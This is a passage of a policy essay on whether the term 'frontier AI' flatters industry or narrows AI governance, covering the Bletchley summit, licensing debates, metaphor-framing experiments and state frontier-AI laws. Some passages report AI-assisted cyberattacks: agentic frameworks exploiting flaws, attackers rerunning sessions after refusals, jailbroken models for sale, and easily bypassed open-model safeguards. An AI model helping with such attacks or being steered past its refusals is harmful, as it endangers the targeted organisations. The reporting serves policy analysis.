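Some critics reply that calling AI dangerous is itself a way of praising it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that other industries respond to complaints by asking for more evidence of harm, while AI executives use a new tactic of shifting attention to future threats by claiming that their own products could wipe out civilisation. AlgorithmWatch points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of its reactors.

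The nuclear comparison supports the opposite conclusion equally well. If companies normally hide dangers because frightened customers and regulators are bad for business, an executive who volunteers one may believe it is real. Alarm is also not the industry's usual tone. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analysed 14 texts by leading figures in AI, and ten combined faith in a nearly utopian future with the belief that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. One was a 2024 essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which seems intended to counter gloomy predictions.

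Critics could say that hopeful talk sells the product and frightening talk advertises its power. Both may be true, but if every tone a company could take counts as flattery, no evidence could count against the charge. A fairer test is what the speaker gives up. A warning deserves suspicion if the company gives up nothing, but it is harder to dismiss as marketing if it leads the company to delay a profitable model. It also matters who is speaking, since people outside the industry have their own reasons to study what these models might do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* addresses the complaint that such work feeds hype and distracts from present-day harms. It defends looking ahead, provided that the writer is humble about what anyone can know and keeps to futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's technology and society.

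LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni state the worry more exactly as "strategic polysemy", the use of terms that carry a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one at the same time. They argue that such terms can mislead in ways that systematically benefit powerful actors and push risks onto vulnerable people. For example, "bias" can make discrimination sound like a technical glitch. The terms in their summary, which according to Language Log include "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent", do not include "frontier", but it fits the pattern. A company can talk to a regulator about frontier risks and to a customer about frontier performance without saying which meaning it intends.

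Since 2025, businesses have mostly used the word "frontier" in its pleasant sense. Microsoft promotes the "Frontier Firm", its name for a company that organises its work around AI agents. The word here describes the customer instead of the model and has lost any connection with danger, which would put customers off. In a post on X recommending another writer's essay, Akshay Kothari passed on a sharper reading of the industry's move from "foundation model" to "frontier model", in which "foundation" describes a landlord and "frontier" the search to become one. This is a joke, but it suggests that some people in the business associate the word with a land grab and don't mind.

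The pleasant meaning's influence on the public is much less certain. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. The four dominant images were a journey, a journey that is also a race, a war, and a building. Stone found that industry speakers, unlike campaigners, chose their images deliberately, and concluded that the public keeps adopting the industry's view of the world. "Frontier" fits with the journey images. But a count of images in speeches only shows what people say, and they may repeat a phrase without sharing the opinion behind it.

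Public language about AI also became less favourable to the industry. A comparison of AI metaphors on Making Science Public (2025) found a shift from hype after ChatGPT to criticism by 2025, with perhaps a later turn towards better-informed optimism. Officials and companies were making "frontier AI" a standard term in the same years, so any flattering effect the term had was too weak to keep the public admiring the industry.

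## The criticism that the term narrows governance to the largest developers

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, a campaign to give communities a say over data and AI, organised the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC). *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. They objected more to what a summit on frontier systems would leave out than to the word "frontier".

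A focus on frontier AI can narrow governance by leading officials to consider fewer risks, listen to fewer people, or examine only the models when the harm comes from how people use them. Critics often made these complaints together, but each complaint needs a separate answer.

### Which risks belonged at the summit

In the full letter, which the TUC published, the signatories complained of speculation about remote "existential risks" when AI was already hurting people. They said an algorithm could get a worker fired, a lender could mark down an applicant because of their postcode, and police forces were using discredited software to predict crime. They added that tackling such problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks. This is a better argument than calling the future risks imaginary, because a government that has learned to investigate biased hiring software has inspectors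 and legal powers that it could later use on more dangerous systems.

Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions. If so, the problem was urgent, but ministers could have dealt with it without an international summit.

The UK government had anticipated the complaint in its scope paper of 26 September. The summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, which officials thought needed urgent international discussion. They said they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but considered these "best addressed" elsewhere. They named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and each country's own policies, which in Britain meant the white paper of March 2023.

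Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", Infosecurity Magazine reported. Dividing work between several forums is reasonable if each does its share, but Britain's share was a plan that left the rules as they were. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, wanted the government to publish a "gaps analysis" of where existing regulation fell short, according to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, and this would have been a good test of the government's answer.

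The membership of existing forums was another difficulty. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Nigeria, that were not represented in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. This was a good reason to hold a new summit, but it also meant that they had no seat in most of the forums where Britain was sending the other risks.

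The word "frontier" explains only part of this narrowing, because officials made two choices: which models to cover and which risks. They could have kept the name and still discussed discrimination by frontier models. A frontier model can write an unfair assessment of a job applicant as well as help a hacker, and the scope paper acknowledged that AI "both at the frontier and not" could cause the wider harms.

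The agenda had widened by November. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told PoliticsHome that the government's original proposal focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity, but that the government added other risks after hearing responses over the summer. These included misinformation on a scale that could affect democratic institutions. CSIS describes four subjects of discussion at the summit: misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of control, and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, including bias, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth.

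In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised to cooperate on "the broad range of risks", but they used the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" only for frontier models. Jack Stilgoe, who had accused the UK government of letting the industry set the agenda, was "pleasantly surprised" by how many risks the declaration covered, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

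The September paper is therefore a poor guide to what governments were willing to sign in November. However, it is easy to list a risk in a declaration, and The Oxford Scientist judged that the summit had still dealt mostly with frontier models and had largely overlooked problems such as unfair uses of AI in the justice system. President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, covered safety tests as well as civil rights and workers' rights, so one document could evidently deal with both kinds of risk. Vice-President Kamala Harris made the critics' case in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, asking whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

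The risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a middle position, welcoming the agreement on frontier risks but saying that it must not detract from work on concrete harms. In 2025, after a summit with a much broader agenda, he argued in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* against trying to cover everything at one event. He expected this to confuse issues that people understand better separately, worsen tension between the groups that care about them, and produce weak agreements on all of them. He also thought the United States was more likely to cooperate on a narrow subject.

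His argument justifies separate meetings. Critics of the Bletchley summit could accept that argument if the meetings on present-day harms had comparable political weight, but in November 2023 the prime minister and the heads of the leading companies were at Bletchley.

### Who got a seat

The scope paper limited the summit to around 100 participants. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the event, defended the limit on X. In posts quoted by the technology news site Tech Monitor, he said the places would be roughly split between ministers, chief executives of frontier companies, academics and civil society. He thought it appropriate to invite the companies building the most powerful models because the subject was frontier risk, and he denied that this would help them to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. He wrote that companies with potentially dangerous systems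 should face more scrutiny and that those with a narrower focus "should be free to innovate". He also gave the small venue as a reason for the limit, according to the technology site Verdict.

Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, objected that governments would be making decisions without the start-ups affected by them. She had an interest in the matter as an investor, but a small company that builds on another developer's model may learn things about its failures that the developer does not know. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a group that works on AI standards, complained more broadly that governments and large companies could not know all the harms of AI without hearing from the people who suffer them.

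Clifford's defence explains why the maker of a small medical chatbot had no seat, but it explains less convincingly why so few other groups had one. If a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a hospital, the victims are patients and nurses, and their representatives have as much reason to attend as the developer. According to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations in town for the summit gathered at the British Library instead. One of the few campaigners at Bletchley asked why those invited came mostly from Britain and the United States if this was a global conversation.

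Clifford thought an invitation to Bletchley exposed a company to scrutiny, while the critics saw it as a chance to influence the rules. The heads of the leading companies received both the scrutiny and the chance to influence the rules there. Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford objected to their prominent role because executives "by definition, cannot regulate themselves".

### Jeremy Howard's case against licensing

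A licensing law would matter for longer than the guest list of a two-day event, because it could decide for years who may build the best models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had warned about this in July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a response to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues that had come out four days earlier. Two of that paper's lead authors had let him read it in advance, and another co-author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him sharpen his criticism.

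Howard argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made impossible to misuse, because it can attempt almost any task. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the public from having the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full model, so they can retrain it, study its parameters and use it to build a better one, which increases their lead.

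If AI became extremely powerful, Howard continued, everyone who cared about money or power would need full access to it. Some would steal a model, which is a file of numbers and easy to copy. Others would build their own, which he estimated would cost about $100 million. Thousands of businesses could afford that, since even the smallest company on the Fortune Global 2000 list had annual revenue of $7 billion. Licensing would therefore keep dangerous models only from those who couldn't build one and wouldn't steal one, he argued. The licensing board would also be worth capturing, because it would control access to the most powerful technology in the world.

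The word "frontier" matters here because a newcomer would need a licence only when it was catching up with the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned that licences could concentrate power, but Howard thought the damage would be too great for safeguards to contain.

He preferred to regulate how people use AI. For example, anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety check first. Governments could also protect the laboratories and machines that an attacker would need. He wanted the models themselves to be open, so that the world's security experts could study them and use them for defence.

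Events since 2023 have given this argument mixed support. Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Yet unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. He could reply that their developer was using them at the time, but rules about use would then have to apply inside the developer's laboratory before release, which is much of what the July 2023 paper proposed.

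The same incident supports his case for openness. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Hugging Face needed open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, to fend off the attack. One incident is not enough to establish whether such models help defenders more than attackers overall. Martin reports that David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

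Howard was right that a gap would open between insiders and the public, but it opened without licensing, as the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI show. A government that rejected licensing to avoid concentrating power would still have had to deal with that gap.

### Dobbe's argument that harm arises in use

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thought that certifying frontier models was the wrong approach even if every company could take part. He explained why three weeks after the summit in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He argued that AI companies try to make a model's answers more acceptable and reliable, but safety engineers learned long ago that reliable software is not necessarily safe, because accidents come from the way software interacts with people, other machines and its surroundings.

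In an imaginary hospital, a model summarises 200 patient records a day and gets 98% of them right, so it makes four mistakes a day. If a nurse has enough time to check each summary, perhaps no patient is harmed. If managers have cut the nurse's hours because the model is so good, some of the mistakes will reach patients. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so no test of the model alone could distinguish them.

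Dobbe also invoked what engineers call the curse of flexibility. Software is so easy to extend that it can become too complex for anyone to say what it should and should not do, and then nobody can vouch for it. He considered large language models an extreme case and called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. Businesses that build on the models find it even harder to vouch for them, because the developers do not let them inspect how the models work.

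Dobbe expected certification to protect the companies' secrecy and market power without making anyone safer. He compared it to the case of the Peanut Corporation of America, whose salmonella-contaminated food killed nine people despite a certification system. When a batch tested positive, the company's chief executive had staff test again until they got a negative result. Dobbe wanted governments to adopt the methods of system safety, a discipline that matured in aviation and nuclear energy. These methods are used to look for danger in the whole process, and they apply to large and small models alike.

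The peanut case supports Dobbe's argument less than he wanted. The company cheated, which is a reason to have independent testers, and Ian Hogarth had given much the same reason for the British taskforce. Dobbe also went too far in denying that the danger had anything to do with a model's capabilities. In AISI's Zero Energy test, every model faced the same network, so only the models' abilities can explain why GPT-6 Astra always got in and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

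That test was also closer to Dobbe's ideas than a quiz would have been, because it put the models in a realistic setting with tools and a target. By the Seoul summit of 2024, others had taken up his point about use. Technical experts and civil society groups wanted evaluations of how AI systems interact with people and institutions in real situations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. Dobbe's argument is strongest for everyday harms of the kind in the open letter. A lender can discriminate with a very simple model, and testing frontier models would not reveal it.

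### Dangerous models behind the leaders

Even people who care mainly about severe risks may doubt that the leading models are the ones to watch. An older, less capable model may reach far more people, with nobody monitoring how they use it. Andrew Strait, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a related complaint in July 2023, calling "frontier model" a moving target that "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention", as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

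AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models also cost much less to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards, according to The Decoder.

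Estimates of the gap vary. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who criticised the frontier metaphor, says in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that small open models, especially several working together, are "just as good" as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The measurements do not support this. An independent evaluation compared the open model Kimi 2.5 with leading American models released within about two months of it. According to Lawfare, Kimi 2.5 was competitive at structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. An American government analysis, reported by The Decoder, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones in hacking ability since early 2025.

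Even if open models do lag behind frontier models, the lag may be too short to protect anyone. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would give open models similar abilities between August and November. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that a senior AISI official thought open models could soon reach that level.

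The best evidence of what attackers use is NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post that three NCSC employees published on 24 November. It describes a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Security teams had designed these programs to test their own defences. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the post as saying that attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

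Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described one such attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. After 90 minutes the AI agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a common mistake that lets an outsider run commands on a website's database. Loui said attackers were getting good enough results from older models such as DeepSeek's. If a model refused a request, they could start a new session and try again.

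These reports show that models less advanced than the leading ones do real damage, but not that the damage is of the severe kind the July paper was about. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy enough for defenders to detect, although Martin notes that future frameworks may be stealthier. The attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost. A week later the NCSC was also warning about the leading models.

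The NCSC post is also imperfect evidence about open models, because the published accounts do not give the number of attacks that used them, and an illegal reseller might be selling access to one of the newest models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were also selling jailbroken models. But another NCSC report, on the threat up to 2027, had predicted that most cyber threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open models, and the autumn attacks fit that forecast.

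A less capable model can enable more successful attacks than a better one if it refuses fewer requests. Suppose that criminals send each of two models 1,000 requests for help with attacks on poorly protected businesses. The better model refuses 91.5% of them, the rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on such requests, and always succeeds when it helps, so it produces 85 successful attacks. The open model never refuses and succeeds 30% of the time, an invented figure, so it produces 300. Against a well-defended network the result could be reversed, because the open model might never get in. The calculation also leaves out repeated requests, which determined criminals would make to both models.

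The autumn attacks also support Dobbe's argument. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups are using Artex, which is a framework rather than a model. With such a framework, an old model that seemed fairly harmless in a chat window can break into a company that has neglected its software updates. A regulator who tested only the model would miss the framework and the outdated software, which also made the attack possible.

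Tests of the leading models are still useful. Open models tend to reach the same abilities a few months later, so defenders can use the tests to learn what to prepare for. AISI worries that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time. But a rule that covers only the current leaders will do nothing about those abilities once they have reached cheaper models that anyone can download.

### Narrow models

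A frontier AI rule can also miss a dangerous model because the model does only one thing. Anderljung and colleagues knowingly left such models, including programs that search for more virulent pathogens, to other laws.

The UK government was less strict and allowed some narrow systems into the summit's scope, because nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be. It also pointed out that a general model might use narrow ones as tools. For example, a chatbot with little knowledge of poisons could run a program that predicts toxicity and explain the results to a beginner. If separate laws cover the chatbot and the program, each system might look acceptable on its own.

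The exclusion is therefore safe only if somebody writes the other law and considers how the two kinds of model work together. Biden's executive order partly addressed this. According to CSIS, developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, at a lower level of computing power than any other kind of model.

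## Whether the name changed policy: experiments on wording and the record since 2023

Critics who think that "frontier AI" flatters the industry or narrows governance assume that an official who hears the term will think or act differently from one who hears "foundation model". The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI that includes "frontier model", argues that metaphors affect technology policy at every stage, from investment to court rulings. Many of its examples are historical, such as the Soviet campaigns of the early 1950s against cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", which steered researchers away from thinking machines.

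Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the effect of the term "frontier AI". The closest evidence comes from experiments on other names for AI and on metaphors for other political problems.

### Other names for the same system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten names for systems that make or support decisions. In their first experiment, 397 people, mostly British, each rated a system they knew only by one of these names. They saw "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike and harder to control than a "computer program", and as more capable than an "algorithm". The name explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed and 11% in how complex it seemed.

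But the name made almost no difference when the same people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as reading X-rays or predicting the weather. On a five-point scale, the average rating for each name was within 0.14 points of the rating for "artificial intelligence", a difference that could easily be chance. The task mattered far more, with ratings 1.7 points lower for diagnosing mental illness than for identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human hid some effect, because people may have taken every name to mean "not a person".

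In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. A human manager or a system with one of six names either assigned him factory maintenance work or evaluated his phone calls with customers. Overall, people thought the decisions were fairer, and trusted them more, when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made them than when "artificial intelligence" did. But "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six names for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning his work. The name had no effect on a longer, seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just. Only about 44 people read each of the 14 versions of the story, so some of the finer differences may be due to chance.

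These results make it plausible that the word "frontier" makes a model sound more advanced. They don't show that sounding more advanced would help the company selling the model, because "artificial intelligence" sounded more capable than "algorithm" but people trusted it less. A name probably matters most to people who have no other information, and officials know much more about the models they regulate than these participants knew about the system that managed Chris.

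### Crime as a beast or a virus

"Frontier" is also a metaphor, and the best-known experiments on political metaphors are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. Enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, was proposed by 74% of those who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest preferred social reforms, such as better schools. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them, while most of the others pointed to the statistics.

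In the next experiment, the two versions of the report differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", and the results for the 253 people analyzed were almost the same as before, 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus". The difference disappeared when people gave a synonym for one of the words and then read a report that contained neither. The metaphor also had no effect on which part of the problem people wanted to investigate when it came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. If so, a metaphor in the title of a summit or a law would be well placed to have this effect, because people read the title first.

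*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found the effect again when people chose from a list of measures instead of suggesting their own. Other researchers then had trouble repeating it. For *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version that called crime "a problem", and they tested the report with and without its other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In the first two experiments, they also asked people for their views before they read the report.

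None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they read. The first three experiments, with about 250 people each, could easily have missed a small effect, so Steen and colleagues included 1,026 people in the fourth. Enforcement was the first choice of 53% of those who read crime described as a beast, 55% of those who read it described as a virus and 56% of those who read it described as a problem.

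Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that one of the answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed its meaning. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had rated it 59 in the earlier study, but a new group in 2014 rated it 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform and combined data from the fourth experiment with new data of their own, 34.0% of the beast readers chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of the virus readers.

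A sceptic could object that they changed the scoring after the other team had found nothing, and that under the old scoring the combined data pointed the opposite way. Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed answer. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Of those who read the beast version, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus version. The difference was only just statistically significant by the usual test.

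A small German study did little to settle the matter. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 people and reported a successful replication. But a quarter of the answers mixed enforcement and reform equally, and the result was significant only when the researchers excluded these answers and used a one-sided test.

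The metaphor probably has an effect, but a much smaller one than the first experiments suggested. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the effect as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. But in their experiment with two answers, the metaphor moved opinion by about 8 percentage points, while the parties were 22 points apart.

### How much one word could do

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. Each experiment compared a political metaphor with a plain version of the same message, which excluded the original crime study. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. By convention, even 0.20 is a small effect.

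They also separated metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. Writing that a government is "under fire" over the euro uses metaphorical words, while reporting an election entirely in terms of who is ahead uses the concept of a race, even if the word "race" never appears. Words had an average effect of 0.04, which would move a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Concepts had an average effect of 0.22, which would move the same reader to about the 59th. Words changed people's beliefs about the facts (0.27) more than their attitudes (0.03). These averages may be a little high, since studies published in journals tended to find larger effects than unpublished ones.

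Swapping "frontier model" for "foundation model" in a document changes only its wording. If the swap has an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, an experiment would need nearly 20,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, so a study of a few hundred people that found no effect would be weak evidence that there is none. A whole policy paper about racing rivals into unknown territory would build the metaphor into its concepts and might have a larger effect, but it would also contain arguments that could persuade readers whatever vocabulary it used.

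Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of wording separately from content. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version used humanlike language, such as saying that models "think", and the other described the same facts in mechanical terms. Another group read unaltered articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, the 815 people in the analysis answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works.

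The humanlike wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The 97 people who read about catastrophic risks became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, although their views on responsibility and jobs hardly changed.

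This suggests that a minister who reads a report on biological weapons will respond more to the weapons than to the word "frontier". But the result comes from a single reading session. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects might build up over years of exposure, and officials have been reading "frontier" since 2023.

### Laws for frontier developers

If the name has protected the largest developers, laws that use it should be light, or those companies should at least welcome them. The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill whose title referred to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models". It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors, and it would have allowed the state to sue them.

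OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the legislature made many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Critics of the term "frontier" make much the same argument, which in this case helped the large developers that opposed the bill.

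Newsom then asked for the expert report that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published in 2025, and in September of that year he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers don't need a licence or state approval to release a model, and fines go up to $1 million per violation.

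In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado explains that SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but applies its strictest rules only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which a developer trains on a larger model's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, and a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives uses it too.

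Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European arrangements, and Meta called the finished law a positive step. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support while still asking for a federal law. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the act.

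These laws are light and the companies accepted them, which fits part of the critics' prediction. But most of the same companies fought SB 1047, which also used the word "frontier". They responded to what each bill required of them.

The laws also don't exclude newcomers in the way Jeremy Howard feared licensing would. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold is exempt from California's strictest duties until its revenue reaches $500 million, while OpenAI and Google have to comply immediately. Small companies would keep this exemption even if many more models eventually crossed the threshold.

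Ball observes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and have more often exploited existing ones. A prominent exception came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. He did not need the term "frontier AI" to make the proposal, since Anderljung and colleagues gave it its regulatory meaning two months later. A year after Altman's testimony, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though the bill did not require a licence.

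The European Union offers a rough comparison, because its AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" without making "frontier" a legal category. The Act's compute threshold is lower than California's, though a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The companion code of practice concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This list of severe risks is similarly short to the American one, which suggests that the word "frontier" was not what narrowed the list in America.

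### Whether other risks disappeared

American states kept regulating everyday harms after they began regulating frontier models. Maldonado lists Colorado's law on automated decision-making, California's rules on the same subject and amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act. These apply to people who use AI for tasks such as hiring, whatever the size of the model. California and Illinois also have frontier laws, so legislators there evidently had time for both. A fair comparison would also need to include the budgets and staff for enforcing each kind of rule.

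The international summits grew broader. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but the governments' declaration gave innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety. The Paris summit of February 2025 covered jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. India organised the New Delhi summit of February 2026 around "people, planet and progress".

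The term "frontier AI" was still used in New Delhi, where companies made "frontier AI" commitments to share data on how people use their products and to test models in more languages. Neither subject has much to do with biological weapons, so the term is evidently compatible with a wide agenda.

This record counts against the prediction that the term would keep later meetings narrow. But it should give the critics of Bletchley only limited comfort, because much of the attention once given to severe risks went to commerce. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A trade union that wanted the summits to deal with unfair dismissal by algorithm could reasonably feel that its concern had been passed over first for severe risks and then for commerce.

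Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

For people worried about discrimination, this was the clearest narrowing since 2023. But "frontier" had been gone from the institute's name for 15 months. The new emphasis suited a government that wanted AI to bring economic growth and had just sided with the United States in Paris. It also included some harms that are already common, such as fraud, so even this change did not clearly separate future risks from present ones.

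### Interviews about industry influence

Some critics would say that the agenda matters less than who sets it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to regulatory capture partly because the technology changes quickly and companies have superior knowledge and resources.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy to examine what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how they were doing it. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned control of information, and seven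 mentioned officials deferring to companies because of their status.

A flattering name would fall under agenda-setting or status, so the interviews give the critics' theory some support. But 17 interviews cannot show how common these practices are, and a channel that 15 experts mention is not necessarily stronger than one that seven mention. Wei and colleagues also recorded what the experts believed, and did not measure whether any rule had changed as a result or compare the effects of different terms. Their interviews took place before SB 53 and the later state laws.

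### Why the record cannot isolate the word

Measuring the effect of the term "frontier AI" on policy would require knowing what governments would have done in 2023 without it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would still have come out, and the heads of the leading companies would still have warned of extinction. Rishi Sunak might well have held the same summit and called it a summit on foundation models. Later events had other powerful causes, including an American election and governments' hopes of attracting investment.

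Officials' existing concerns may also have influenced their choice of word. Those already worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks had good reason to adopt "frontier", because researchers on those dangers were using it. They would then have used the word and produced narrow policies even if the word had no effect on their decisions.

The word "frontier" has very little effect in a finished law. SB 1047 had it in its title, but its operative clauses used the term "covered models". If California's legislators replaced "frontier model" with "covered model" in SB 53 and kept the same numerical thresholds, the law would bind the same companies.

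The name could have more influence earlier, when someone decides what a meeting or a new institution will cover. Emails or minutes showing that an official dropped a subject because it was "not frontier" would be much better evidence than anything published so far. The closest public document is the British scope paper of September 2023, but it acknowledges that frontier models could also cause the harms it left to other forums.

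## Whether another term would do better

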